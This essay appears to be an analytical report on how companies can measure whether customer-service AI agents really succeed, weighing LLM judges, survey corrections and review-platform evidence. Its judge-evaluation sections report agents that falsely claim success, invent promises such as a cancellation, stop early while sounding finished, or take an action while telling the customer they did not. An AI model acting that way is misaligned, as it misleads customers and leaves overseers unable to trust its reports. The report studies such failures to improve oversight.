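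The shopper and the supervisor had different instructions and saw different things, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated the two. He built a simulated refund desk and inserted one fault into each correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

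A judge model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. When it was given every step but told to judge the reply, it caught 138 of the 200.

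The step-by-step judge often missed false claims in the agent's reply. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge always caught one of the four promises, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 attempts. It also did worse when a language model ran the refund desk and made its own mistakes. A rule-based check found 13 faulty runs, of which the judge caught six. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written something that read like a resolution. Mohammadi used small models and one simulated desk, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger judges.

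When agents fail, they often stop early but sound finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations. Five judge models read the full records and tried to tell these false claims from real successes. None reached an AUC above 0.65 under any set of instructions, even when some of them also received the benchmark's task specification. They gave too much weight to confident closing messages. The supervisor in the Amazon study scored higher, at 0.73, probably in part because it also faced easier failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't help.

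Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help, either. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a test in which a judge reading transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the complete server logs. In response, the researchers wrote fixed checks for everything they could express as a rule and left only the rest to the language model.

Chat transcripts can also mislead in the opposite direction. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examines how well banking agents follow conduct rules. Two LLM judges with access to the agents' actions agreed that in 26.1% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent took an action but told the customer it had not. Anyone who read only the messages would record a correct refusal, as would a customer who had not checked her account.

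*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for judges that can gather evidence before they decide, for instance by querying the database or rerunning a step. This seems right for bookings and refunds, since the judge can look up the result in the database instead of inferring it from a transcript.

The company also has to act on what the judge finds. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic gate that could block a faulty version flagged nothing. The judge had detected such defects, and across 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or with order confirmations. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". Nobody had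 connected the gate to those scores either.

### Tasks with an outcome to check

Whether a company can verify its agent's success depends heavily on the task. A refund or a changed booking leaves a record, but good advice may not.

| Task | What the company can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Payment records show the right amount | Whether the customer deserved an exception to the policy |
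| Booking change | The reservation shows the new flight | Whether the flight suits her other plans |
| Code repair | The program passes its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Factual answer | The cited sources support it | Whether it covers what the user needed |
| Advice | Experts consider it sound | Points on which experts disagree |

For agents that operate websites, Anthropic recommends confirming that the order exists in the seller's systems, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was placed. For research agents, it suggests checking whether sources support the claims and whether the answer covers key facts, and it warns that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) asked users to rate agents again after checking the result, but only for tasks that changed a website. To verify an informational answer, users would have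 had to read the pages it cited.

Companies can still verify advice by paying experts to check it. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), domain experts graded 747 conversations from a customer support service. They found at least one error in 25.9% of conversations in the control group and in 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained agent. Customers ask because they don't know the answer, so one who got a wrong answer about her account might well have rated it highly.

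Outcomes are harder to verify in live service than in benchmarks, because nobody writes down the correct final state in advance for a real customer. Anthropic lists this lack of a known right answer among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems. A company can still compare its agent's claims with its own records. If the agent told a customer that it had refunded $245, the company can look for the refund in its payment system. The company can also check whether the agent followed fixed rules, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing anything. Neither check will reveal needs that the customer never mentioned, so the company still has to ask her about those.

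### What checking costs

The easiest check is whether a conversation ended normally, because the software already has this information. Bodhwani and colleagues found it useful for catching versions of an agent that broke off in the middle of a task. But it is nearly useless for measuring success in general, since 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations among their 25 agents ended normally. This casts doubt on vendors' assumed resolutions, which also depend on how a conversation ends, although real customers may complain or come back where simulated ones would not.

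Rule-based checks cost little to run, but someone has to write them and update them whenever a policy or product changes. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks drawn from real failures.

An LLM judge costs a few cents per transcript. In the Amazon study, the added cost was about $0.60 per decision about an agent version. Checking whether the judge is accurate costs more. At Nubank, three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each judge, and the team then tuned the judges' instructions automatically. Gupta and colleagues report results for four judges, which matched the analysts' majority verdict in 73% to 89% of test cases. Always choosing the more common label would have matched it in 51% to 78%. Bodhwani and colleagues advise retesting a judge against verified outcomes whenever the company changes the judge or the simulated customer, or must choose between nearly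 equal agents.

Expert review costs the most per conversation, but a company can review only a sample. The experts who audited τ²-bench and similar benchmarks took about 11 minutes per run. At that pace, a company with 10,000 conversations a month could review a random 400 in about 73 hours, enough to estimate its success rate to within about five percentage points. At $50 an hour, this would cost roughly $3,700, about half of what the company in the earlier example would pay for its resolutions at Fin's prices. Reviewing once a quarter would cut the average cost to about $1,200 a month.

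## The case for correcting the survey

Survey statisticians would accept most of these criticisms but keep the survey, because they are used to correcting for errors of known size. Self-reported success rates have two sources of error, since most users never answer and some of those who do are wrong. Statisticians have a formula for correcting each error, but both formulas need data from outside the survey.

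### Missing answers

Assume for now that every user who answers is right about whether the agent did the task. In the invented month described earlier, 1,000 of 10,000 users answered the resolution question, a response rate of 10%, and 85% of them said yes. The true success rate is an average of the people who answered and the people who didn't, in proportion to their numbers:

true rate = response rate × respondents' rate + (1 − response rate) × nonrespondents' rate

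The company reports only the respondents' rate. Subtracting the true rate from it gives the nonresponse bias, which is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't:

nonresponse bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' rate − nonrespondents' rate)

If the agent succeeded for 60% of the users who did not answer, the true rate is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 60% = 62.5%, and the reported 85% is 22.5 points too high. The usual margin of error, about two points, does not include this error because it assumes that the 1,000 answers came from a random sample of users.

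When few people answer, the gap between the two groups affects the bias far more than the exact response rate does. With the same 25-point gap, a response rate of 5% would produce a bias of about 24 points, only slightly more than 22.5. With no gap, there would be no bias at either response rate.

The company doesn't know how the silent users fared, but it can calculate limits on the agent's success rate without guessing. If the agent failed all 9,000 of them, its success rate was 8.5%. If it succeeded for all of them, the rate was 98.5%. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, but survey statisticians were doing the same calculation decades ago. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of people who didn't respond to the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, gives an example with 25% nonresponse, in which an estimate of 50% becomes a range from 37.5% to 62.5%.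 The width of the range always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which makes it 90 points for the company's survey.

A 90-point range is too wide to help the company choose an agent, but the company can narrow it with facts or assumptions it is willing to defend. Suppose it counts each of the month's 2,500 handovers to human staff as a failure, and all 1,000 answers came from the other 7,500 conversations. The upper limit then falls to 73.5%. Fin's rules gave the same success rate for that month, so a rate that counts silence as success is the best possible case rather than an estimate. The company might also assume that the agent succeeded for at least 40% of the users who didn't answer, and for no more than 85%, the rate among respondents. Under those assumptions alone, the range would run from 44.5% to 85%, and publishing it would be much more honest than publishing 85% plus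 or minus two.

### What 1,000 answers are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a survey average as the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − response rate) / response rate) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all 10,000 conversations. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 62.5% success rate, it is 0.484. The middle term depends only on the response rate and equals 3 when that rate is 10%. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between succeeding and answering across all the conversations, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It would be zero if successful and unsuccessful users were equally likely to answer.

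The formula is exact algebra, so anyone who knows the error can work out ρ. In the invented month, 0.225 = ρ × 3 × 0.484, which gives a ρ of about 0.155. This seemingly small value means that 13.6% of successful users answered (850 of 6,250), compared with 4% of unsuccessful ones (150 of 3,750).

Meng then asks how large a random sample would have to be to be equally accurate. The typical error of a random sample of n users is σ/√n, and setting this equal to 0.225 gives an n of 4.6. The company's 1,000 answers are therefore about as accurate as answers from five users picked at random. Collecting more answers in the same way would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). If the service had 10 million conversations and a million answers, and users had the same habits of answering,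 the million answers would still be about as accurate as five from randomly chosen users, but the conventional margin of error would shrink to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Much smaller differences in who answers also bias the survey. Suppose 11.2% of successful users and 8.1% of unsuccessful ones respond, so that ρ is 0.05. The survey would then report about 70% instead of 62.5%, and 1,000 answers would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 44. Meng estimates a ρ of around −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. At that ρ, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

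Nobody can calculate ρ from the answers alone, because everyone in the sample answered. Calculating it requires learning the true rate in another way at least once. Pollsters learn the true result after each election, and Meng suggests using the defect measured in one election as a guide to its likely size in the next. A company could similarly check the outcomes of one month's conversations to estimate the defect in later months, but it would have to assume that its users' habits stayed the same.

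### Why a higher response rate may not help

Sending more reminders can raise the response rate and still increase the bias. Suppose that reminders lead another 1,000 users in the invented month to answer, and that the agent had changed all of their flights correctly. The response rate doubles to 20%, the share of yes answers rises from 85% to 92.5%, and the bias grows from 22.5 points to 30.

Research on household surveys also suggests that the response rate is a poor guide to the error. In a 2006 review of studies that estimated nonresponse bias, Groves found that it was often present. Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialized studies in 2008 and, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), an article by a large group of survey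 researchers, notes that the profession and the public have nevertheless learned to treat response rates as a sign of quality.

The National Research Council gives conflicting examples of whether nonresponse distorts survey results. The Pew Research Center ran one survey in five days and got a 25% response rate, then ran a more thorough version over a much longer period and got 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons, and the other seven differed by only 4 to 8 points. Yet a Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61.4%, higher than either of Pew's, produced an estimate of poor health 19% below that of the national census, which 96.5% of people answered.

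The Pew result probably offers only a little reassurance to companies with low response rates. Even Pew's quick survey had a response rate several times the 2–8% that Fin gives for satisfaction surveys. People also skip a general opinion poll for many reasons unrelated to its questions, such as being at work when the phone rings, whereas a resolution survey asks about an experience that may itself have made someone want to answer or ignore it. Research on volunteering, also described by the National Research Council, is a closer parallel. People who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how many people volunteer.

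### Two enormous surveys and a small one

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest example of a large sample failing to make up for bias. The researchers compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses, so they could check the surveys' overall results against its count, much as an airline can check reported bookings against its database.

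| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The small survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the 250,000 weekly answers from Facebook were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

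The surveys found participants in different ways. Facebook invited its active users, and the Census Bureau invited households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by postal address and gave internet access to members who had none at home. Bradley and colleagues attribute the small Ipsos survey's accuracy more to this careful recruitment than to statistical adjustment.

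The vaccine surveys suggest caution even when a company only wants to know whether an agent's success rate is rising. The two large surveys were off by only a few points in January, but their errors grew as the vaccination campaign went on, so both exaggerated the increase. They also didn't rank the states reliably. In March, the correlation between Facebook's ranking and the CDC's was only 0.31 (1 would mean the same order). By May, it had risen to 0.78, even though the overall error had become worse. A company can therefore safely compare agents or months only if the bias is about the same in each, and it can't tell that from the survey.

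### Wrong answers

People generally know whether they have been vaccinated, but a customer may not know whether an agent has changed her flight, so we cannot assume that every answer is correct.

Two kinds of yes reach the company. Some come from users whose task succeeded, and the share of successes that draw a yes is the true-yes rate. Others are false yeses, and the share of failures that draw one is the false-yes rate. The overall share of yes answers mixes the two:

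observed rate = true rate × true-yes rate + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-yes rate) / (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose that 95% of users whose task was completed say yes, and so do 40% of users whose task failed. The true success rate among the company's 1,000 respondents is then (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%. That is close to the reported 85%, but the result depends heavily on the false-yes rate. The table shows how the result changes with that rate when the true-yes rate stays at 95%. Its margins of error are calculated as if the company knew both rates exactly.

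| False-yes rate | Corrected success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | ±2 points |
| 40% | 82% | ±4 points |
| 60% | 71% | ±6 points |
| 70% | 60% | ±9 points |
| 80% | 33% | ±15 points |

With no false yeses, the corrected rate is higher than 85%, because a few users said no about tasks that had succeeded. At a false-yes rate of 80%, the same 850 yes answers imply that the agent fails two times out of three. The margin of error widens because the formula divides everything, including the sampling error, by the difference between the true-yes and false-yes rates. That difference measures how well the answers separate successes from failures, and the correction stops working as it approaches zero.

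### Answers that nobody can correct

In a real case, a panel read 150 customer-service transcripts for Bodhwani and colleagues and rated satisfaction out of 7. If a rating of 5 or more counts as a yes, the panel said yes to 17 of the 64 successful conversations (26.6%) and 23 of the 86 failed ones (26.7%). The difference, calculated from the unrounded rates, is −0.2 percentage points.

If the panel then read a new batch and found 30% of it satisfying, the formula would return a success rate of about −1,790%. At 26%, it would return 410%. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratings are equally common among successes and failures, so they are compatible with any success rate.

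With only 150 conversations, the real difference could be anywhere from about −14 to +14 points. Even at +14, the formula would multiply every error in the observed rate by seven.

Those satisfaction ratings came from people who had only read the conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the people who had played the customers said whether the agent had completed the task, and their answers were no better. They reported success in 67.0% of the conversations that passed the automatic check and 70.6% of those that failed it, a difference of −3.6 points. If the share of participants reporting success rose from 68.3% to 70%, the formula's estimate of the true rate would fall from 64% to 16%.

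The two overall success rates nearly agreed because the mistakes almost cancelled out. Relative to the check, the participants gave 127 false yeses and 104 false noes. The mistakes might not balance for another agent. If people kept giving false yeses and false noes at the same rates, the survey would report 67% success for an agent that completed 90% of its tasks and 69% for one that completed 30%.

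This calculation assumes the check is always right, but it makes mistakes. Random mistakes would make the difference look smaller than it is, but even if the check were wrong in a random 10% of cases, the underlying difference would be only about −5 points. Correct refusals might matter more. In the most generous case, all 104 disputed passes were well-explained refusals. Counting every such refusal as a yes would raise the true-yes rate to 100% and the false-yes rate to about 84%. The 16-point difference would make a correction possible in principle, but the correction would multiply every error in the observed rate by six.

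The Amazon study's supervisor, the LLM judge that saw each agent's tool calls, accepted 1,460 of about 3,700 conversations, and 292 of those it accepted had failed. It therefore accepted roughly 53% of the successes and 20% of the failures, a difference of 33 points. Its raw figure was much too low, because it accepted only about 40% of conversations when 60% had succeeded. A statistician who knew its error rates could still correct that figure, but nobody can correct the panel's ratings in this way, even if a survey's average happens to be close to the truth.

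However, error rates measured on one sample may not hold on another. On what appears to be the panel's own sample, the supervisor missed 35% of the failures, compared with 20% in the larger set. Correcting the panel's sample with the larger set's error rates would give a success rate of 67%, when the true rate was 43%. The smaller sample included the deliberately impaired agents, so its failures were probably of a different kind. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem when they adjusted the judge's scores for customer type. The adjustment improved the judge's ranking of agents on the data used to fit it, from a correlation of 0.71 to 0.80, but the correlation was 0.68 on a customer type they had left out.

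Companies can get more informative answers by asking later. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users separated success from failure better after checking the website, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.62.

### Weighting the answers

The easiest remedy for missing answers is weighting, which counts answers more heavily when they come from the kinds of users who seldom respond. Suppose the month's 10,000 conversations consisted of 4,000 simple questions about flight times and 6,000 booking changes, and users with simple questions answered the survey far more often than users changing bookings.

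| | Conversations | Answers | Yes answers | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times | 4,000 | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Booking changes | 6,000 | 300 | 185 | 62% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

Flight-time questions make up 70% of the answers but only 40% of the conversations. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives a success rate of 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 62%, or about 75%. This removes 10 points of bias and increases the margin of error only from 2.2 points to 3.4, because the 300 answers about booking changes now count for more.

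If the true rate is 62.5%, however, more than half the bias remains. Weighting assumes that within each group, users who didn't respond succeeded as often as those who did. If customers whose booking change failed were less likely to respond than those whose change went through, reweighting the two groups will not reveal the difference.

Weighting corrects some surveys but not others. In one US education survey described by the National Research Council, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. Demographic weighting can't correct the surveys about volunteering, because volunteers are more likely to respond than non-volunteers in the same demographic group. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey was weighted by age, sex, race, education and state. In one wave, only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and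 weighting corrected that proportion exactly. The survey still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 percentage points in May.

Groves points out that adjustment depends on the quality of the auxiliary variables, meaning what the researcher knows about people who didn't answer. A pollster may know little more than the address of a household that didn't respond, while a company such as an airline has the whole conversation, the agent's tool calls and a record of whether the customer phoned the next day. Whether the customer calls again within a week is probably a better indicator of success than the customer's age, so weighting on it should remove more of the bias. The company still can't tell from the survey how much bias is left.

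### Asking the silent again

Random invitations deal with bias in who gets asked. Copilot Studio introduces this bias by default, because it sends the satisfaction question only to users who have just said yes. If a random sample were drawn from 10,000 conversations and the answers were accurate, Meng's ρ would typically be about 0.01, compared with 0.155 in the invented survey.

But if the company invites 500 random users and only 50 reply, those 50 have chosen themselves just as the 1,000 did. The bias would be the same, and the margin of error would be about 10 points instead of two. A small random sample is useful because the company can follow up with each person in it.

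Statisticians apply the same idea to people who have already ignored a survey. Suppose the company picks 300 of the 9,000 silent users at random, phones them at different times of day and offers them a voucher. If 240 answer and 144 of those (60%) say yes, the estimate for all users is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 60%, or 62.5%, with a margin of about 6 points. Counting the 60 who didn't answer first as all failures and then as all successes gives a range from 52% to 70%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is 18 points wide, compared with 90 points before the follow-up.

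The National Research Council warns that such follow-ups are expensive and need a high response rate themselves. Survey staff can also be tempted to pursue the people who are easiest to reach. *Science and survey management*, on Statistics Canada's website, describes a large US family survey whose final phase favored cases that were more likely to respond. That tends to produce more interviews at a lower cost each, but according to the article, it is unclear what statistical goal the design served. An airline that phoned only the silent customers who had opened its email would have the same problem.

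Reluctant respondents may also give worse answers. The National Research Council reports that in two national surveys, some answers were of lower quality among people who were less likely to respond, judging by signs such as skipped questions and rounded numbers. Getting more people to respond can therefore reduce nonresponse bias but make the answers less accurate. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a customer phoned a week later may have flown by then and know what happened to her booking. It would make sense for the company to phone some of the original respondents too, to see how much their answers had changed.

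More importantly, a follow-up still records only whether users say their task succeeded. The 62.5% estimate assumes they were all right. If respondents and silent users alike say yes after 95% of successes and 40% of failures, the 60% yes rate among silent users means only 36% of them had a successful task. Among the original respondents the figure is still 82%, so the overall success rate is 41%. Each correction looks modest on its own, but together they cut the reported rate by more than half.

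### Adding a verified subsample

Verifying the outcomes of a random sample of conversations deals with both faults. The company can include users who didn't respond, because it is inspecting its own records, and it doesn't have to trust anyone's opinion of the result. Suppose the company pays for the expert review of 400 random conversations described earlier.

At a 10% response rate, the survey adds very little to the precision of the overall figure. Even if all 1,000 respondents were perfectly accurate, so that the company could use its 400 reviews only for users who didn't respond, the margin of error would shrink only from 4.7 points to 4.3. Real answers contain mistakes and would help less. A judge with the supervisor's error rates from the Amazon study, run on all 10,000 conversations, would help slightly more than real answers, making 400 expert reviews about as informative as 450.

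The survey is more useful when the company wants to measure success often but can verify outcomes only occasionally. It can verify a few hundred conversations from people who answered, estimate the true-yes and false-yes rates, and use them to correct the survey in later months. This requires a separate sample, because a random 400 from all conversations would contain only about 40 respondents and perhaps seven failures among those respondents. Even a sample of 400 respondents would include only about 73 failures, enough to measure a false-yes rate of 40% to within 11 points. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected success rate anywhere from 77% to 85%. In the month of the review, the company would do better to ignore the survey and use the 400 verified outcomes, which give 82% with a margin of about four points.

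The correction keeps working in later months only if both error rates stay the same and the same sorts of people keep answering. A new version of the agent can easily break these conditions. Suppose it completes as many tasks as before but sounds more certain when it fails, so the false-yes rate rises from 40% to 50%. The share of yes answers then rises from 85% to 87%. A company still using the old error rates would report that the true success rate among respondents had risen from 82% to 85%, even though it had not changed. The company would need a new verified sample to find the mistake.

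## Who answers, and what silence means

To correct a survey for missing answers, a company needs to know how often the agent succeeded for people who didn't answer. Researchers have come closest to measuring outcomes for such people at hotels and online marketplaces, which keep records of customers who don't respond. For AI agents, most of the evidence shows only how few users answer.

### How many users answer

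The largest recent set of response rates comes from Retently, which sells survey software and so has an interest in showing that surveys still work. The data cover more than 25 million survey invitations that 600 online retailers sent in 2025. Customers answered 5.76% of them overall, but the rate depended heavily on where they saw the question.

| Where the customer met the survey | Response rate |
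|---|---|
| Email | 3.24% |
| Prompt inside an app | 32.34% |
| Link or QR code | 97.61% |

The 97.61% covers only people who had already chosen to click a feedback button or scan a code, not those who ignored them. A question at the end of a chat is most like the in-app prompt, so a company might hope for a response rate near 32%. But Fin estimates that satisfaction surveys get responses in only 2–8% of conversations. Fin isn't neutral either, since it charges for resolutions that it can count without a survey.

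The retailers got answers to 22.54% of effort questions, 9.76% of satisfaction questions and 4.5% of questions about recommending the company. Retently attributes this to people finding it easier to judge one recent event than a whole company. But how the questions were delivered could explain part of the difference, if retailers tend to email the recommendation question and show the effort question in an app. In the last quarter, the retailers sent almost twice as many surveys and the response rate fell to 4.03%, so December's score may come from a different mix of customers than September's.

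People rate AI assistants even less often when they have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 software developers who used an assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

People who join a study answer far more often. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5%. The true response rate may have been higher, because one submission could cover several conversations. Nonresponse can bias a success rate from a trial like this only slightly, but 11 willing participants may not resemble the people who use the agent later.

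Clicked ratings and typed messages can give opposite impressions of user satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73.4% in November. In developers' messages to Cider Chat, strongly negative turns (about 0.2%) outnumbered strongly positive ones (about 0.03%) by roughly seven to one. The products and users differ, but a plausible explanation for the contrast is that satisfied users have nothing more to type. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives this reason for finding positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. A company could therefore make the same assistant look good or bad by choosing which kind of feedback to count.

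### The delighted and the furious

Public reviews seem to support the common claim that only delighted and furious customers reply. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* draws on 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and concludes that ratings cluster at the extremes mainly because people with extreme experiences are more likely to write. But public ratings alone can't settle the matter, since the customers' experiences might really have been that extreme.

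Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, got around this problem with data from a hotel group. The group had private ratings out of 10 from 389,789 guests, whether or not they later wrote a public review. It invited a random quarter of them to post a review as soon as they finished the private survey. The others had to find the hotel's website themselves. Karaman's published model implies the following chances that a guest would post.

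| Private rating | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 39% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Guests at both extremes were more likely to post, so the common claim is partly right. Without an invitation, a guest who had given a 1 was more than six times as likely to post as one who had given a 7. With an invitation, the ratio fell to 1.6.

Guests with less extreme opinions also write uninvited reviews, however. Those who gave a 7 or 8 made up 30% of the survey takers and, at Karaman's estimated rates, would have written about a sixth of the uninvited reviews. Guests with private ratings of 4 or less wrote only 10% of the uninvited reviews, though that was twice their share of survey takers.

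Inviting guests to leave reviews made the mix of reviewers more representative but did not make the average rating more accurate. Reviews from invited and uninvited guests overstated the average private rating by the same amount. A likely reason is that both angry and happy guests were overrepresented among uninvited reviewers, and their ratings partly offset each other. A company that starts inviting every user to rate its agent could therefore learn more about middling experiences and still publish a headline figure as wrong as before.

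The study includes only guests who had answered a satisfaction survey, about 2% of the people the hotel group emailed, so it can't show who answers such surveys. The invited guests may also have been unusually willing to post, since they had just agreed to another request from the same company.

Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, consider another reason moderate reviews are scarce, which is that people with moderate experiences may be quicker to forget about writing one. If so, asking sooner would get more of them to respond. But a customer asked right after using an AI agent may not yet know whether her flight has been changed.

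### What eBay's silent buyers thought

eBay's records cover sales that nobody commented on, which makes silence easier to study there. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, examined 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of them, and 99% of the comments were positive. Dellarocas and Wood doubted that 99% of buyers were satisfied, and they used the missing comments to estimate the real share.

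Their method relies on buyers and sellers being able to rate each other. A sale that goes badly for one side often goes badly for the other, so one side's comment is a clue to why the other side said nothing. When the seller left praise, 26% of buyers said nothing, compared with 71% when the seller left a neutral or negative comment. If silence had nothing to do with how the sale went, the two figures should have been about the same.

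Dellarocas and Wood assumed that people either commented truthfully or stayed silent. They then calculated which mix of experiences and commenting habits was most likely to produce the observed pattern. Their simplest model gave these estimates for buyers.

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of commenting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 1.7% |
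| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

Multiplying the two columns reproduces what eBay's visitors saw, which was that 68% of sales received comments and 99% of those comments were positive. The estimates also imply that about 55% of the silent buyers were dissatisfied, nearly all of them mildly. In a more detailed model that accounted for who commented first, the estimated share of satisfied buyers was 78.9%. If eBay had counted every buyer who didn't complain as a success, as vendors do with assumed resolutions, its success rate would have been 99.3%.

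The 55% figure is less certain than it looks. Fewer than 600 of the 51,062 auctions had a neutral or negative comment from either side, so the estimates depend heavily on a small part of the data. Also, 81% of sellers' negative comments were about buyers who never paid. Such a buyer might stay silent because she had nothing to rate, and the model could wrongly count her as dissatisfied.

A company can't copy this method directly, because AI agents don't usually rate their customers. But it could use another sign of the outcome, such as an error message from the booking system, and check whether users are less likely to answer the survey after an error.

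Some of the silence on eBay came from fear of retaliation. In 2002, a seller could respond to a buyer's complaint by rating the buyer negatively. Once the seller had left praise and could no longer retaliate, very dissatisfied buyers commented at about 2.5 times their earlier rate. Airbnb had a similar problem. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that retaliation declined and ratings fell when Airbnb hid each side's review until both had written one. People using an airline's AI agent have less reason to fear retaliation.

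Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that eBay buyers were still reluctant to report bad experiences even after eBay removed the threat by stopping sellers from rating buyers negatively. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, instead of by the number of ratings. A seller with 100 sales and 60 ratings, 59 of them positive, scores 98% on the usual measure and 59% on theirs. Buyers who had dealt with low-scoring sellers were less likely to buy on eBay again. The share of buyers who left no rating was therefore informative about a seller, even though many of those buyers were happy.

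The 8.5% from the invented month is a similar measure. It divides an agent's confirmed successes by all its conversations, and it might help a company compare two versions of its agent, as long as both ask the same kinds of users the same question at the same point.

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) makes the best case that biased ratings can still be useful. The researchers built a model of eBay in which buyers prefer to share good experiences, and fitted it to the site's records. In the model, 25 sales and about 17 ratings were enough to distinguish a high-quality seller from a low-quality one more than 95% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that average satisfaction can rank agents roughly correctly. But the model has only two kinds of seller, and it relies on online shoppers' guesses about how much the two kinds differ. Two versions of an agent may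 be much harder to tell apart.

Hui and colleagues also found that buyers rated a new seller's early sales more often than later ones. Their explanation is that buyers have less left to learn by the time of the later sales. If people treat AI agents the same way, the response rate will fall as an agent becomes familiar, and a growing share of the responses may come from users it has surprised.

### Paying silent customers to speak

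A more direct way to learn about silent customers is to pay them for an answer. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016. Fradkin and Holtz both worked for the company during part of the project. The guests in the experiment had stayed at a listing with no reviews and still hadn't written one, typically eight or nine days after leaving. Airbnb sent some of them a reminder and offered others a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate by 53%, to 37%, so about 24% reviewed after a reminder alone.

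The extra reviews were only slightly more negative. The share of reviews with negative text was one percentage point higher in the coupon group. The coupon prompted about a third of that group's reviews, so if it didn't change what other guests wrote, the extra reviews were negative about three percentage points more often than the rest.

This result suggests much less dissatisfaction among silent customers than the eBay result does. The Airbnb evidence is also more direct, because it comes from these guests' own reviews rather than from opinions inferred with a model. But 63% of the guests who could have received $25 for a review still didn't write one, and they may have been less happy than those who did. Neither result gives a company a number to use in the nonresponse formula for its own agent. Together they suggest that silent customers are, on average, somewhat less satisfied than those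 who respond, and that the gap varies widely between services.

### When a user of an AI agent goes quiet

A customer who stops typing may have gotten what she wanted or given up. The chat often looks the same either way, but the airline's other records can distinguish some of these cases.

| Why she went quiet | What the airline's records may show |
|---|---|
| The agent moved her flight | New flight in the booking, no further contact about it |
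| She gave up | Old flight in the booking, no further contact |
| She phoned instead | A call about the same booking soon afterwards |
| She wrongly believes that her flight has moved | Old flight in the booking, no contact until she finds out |

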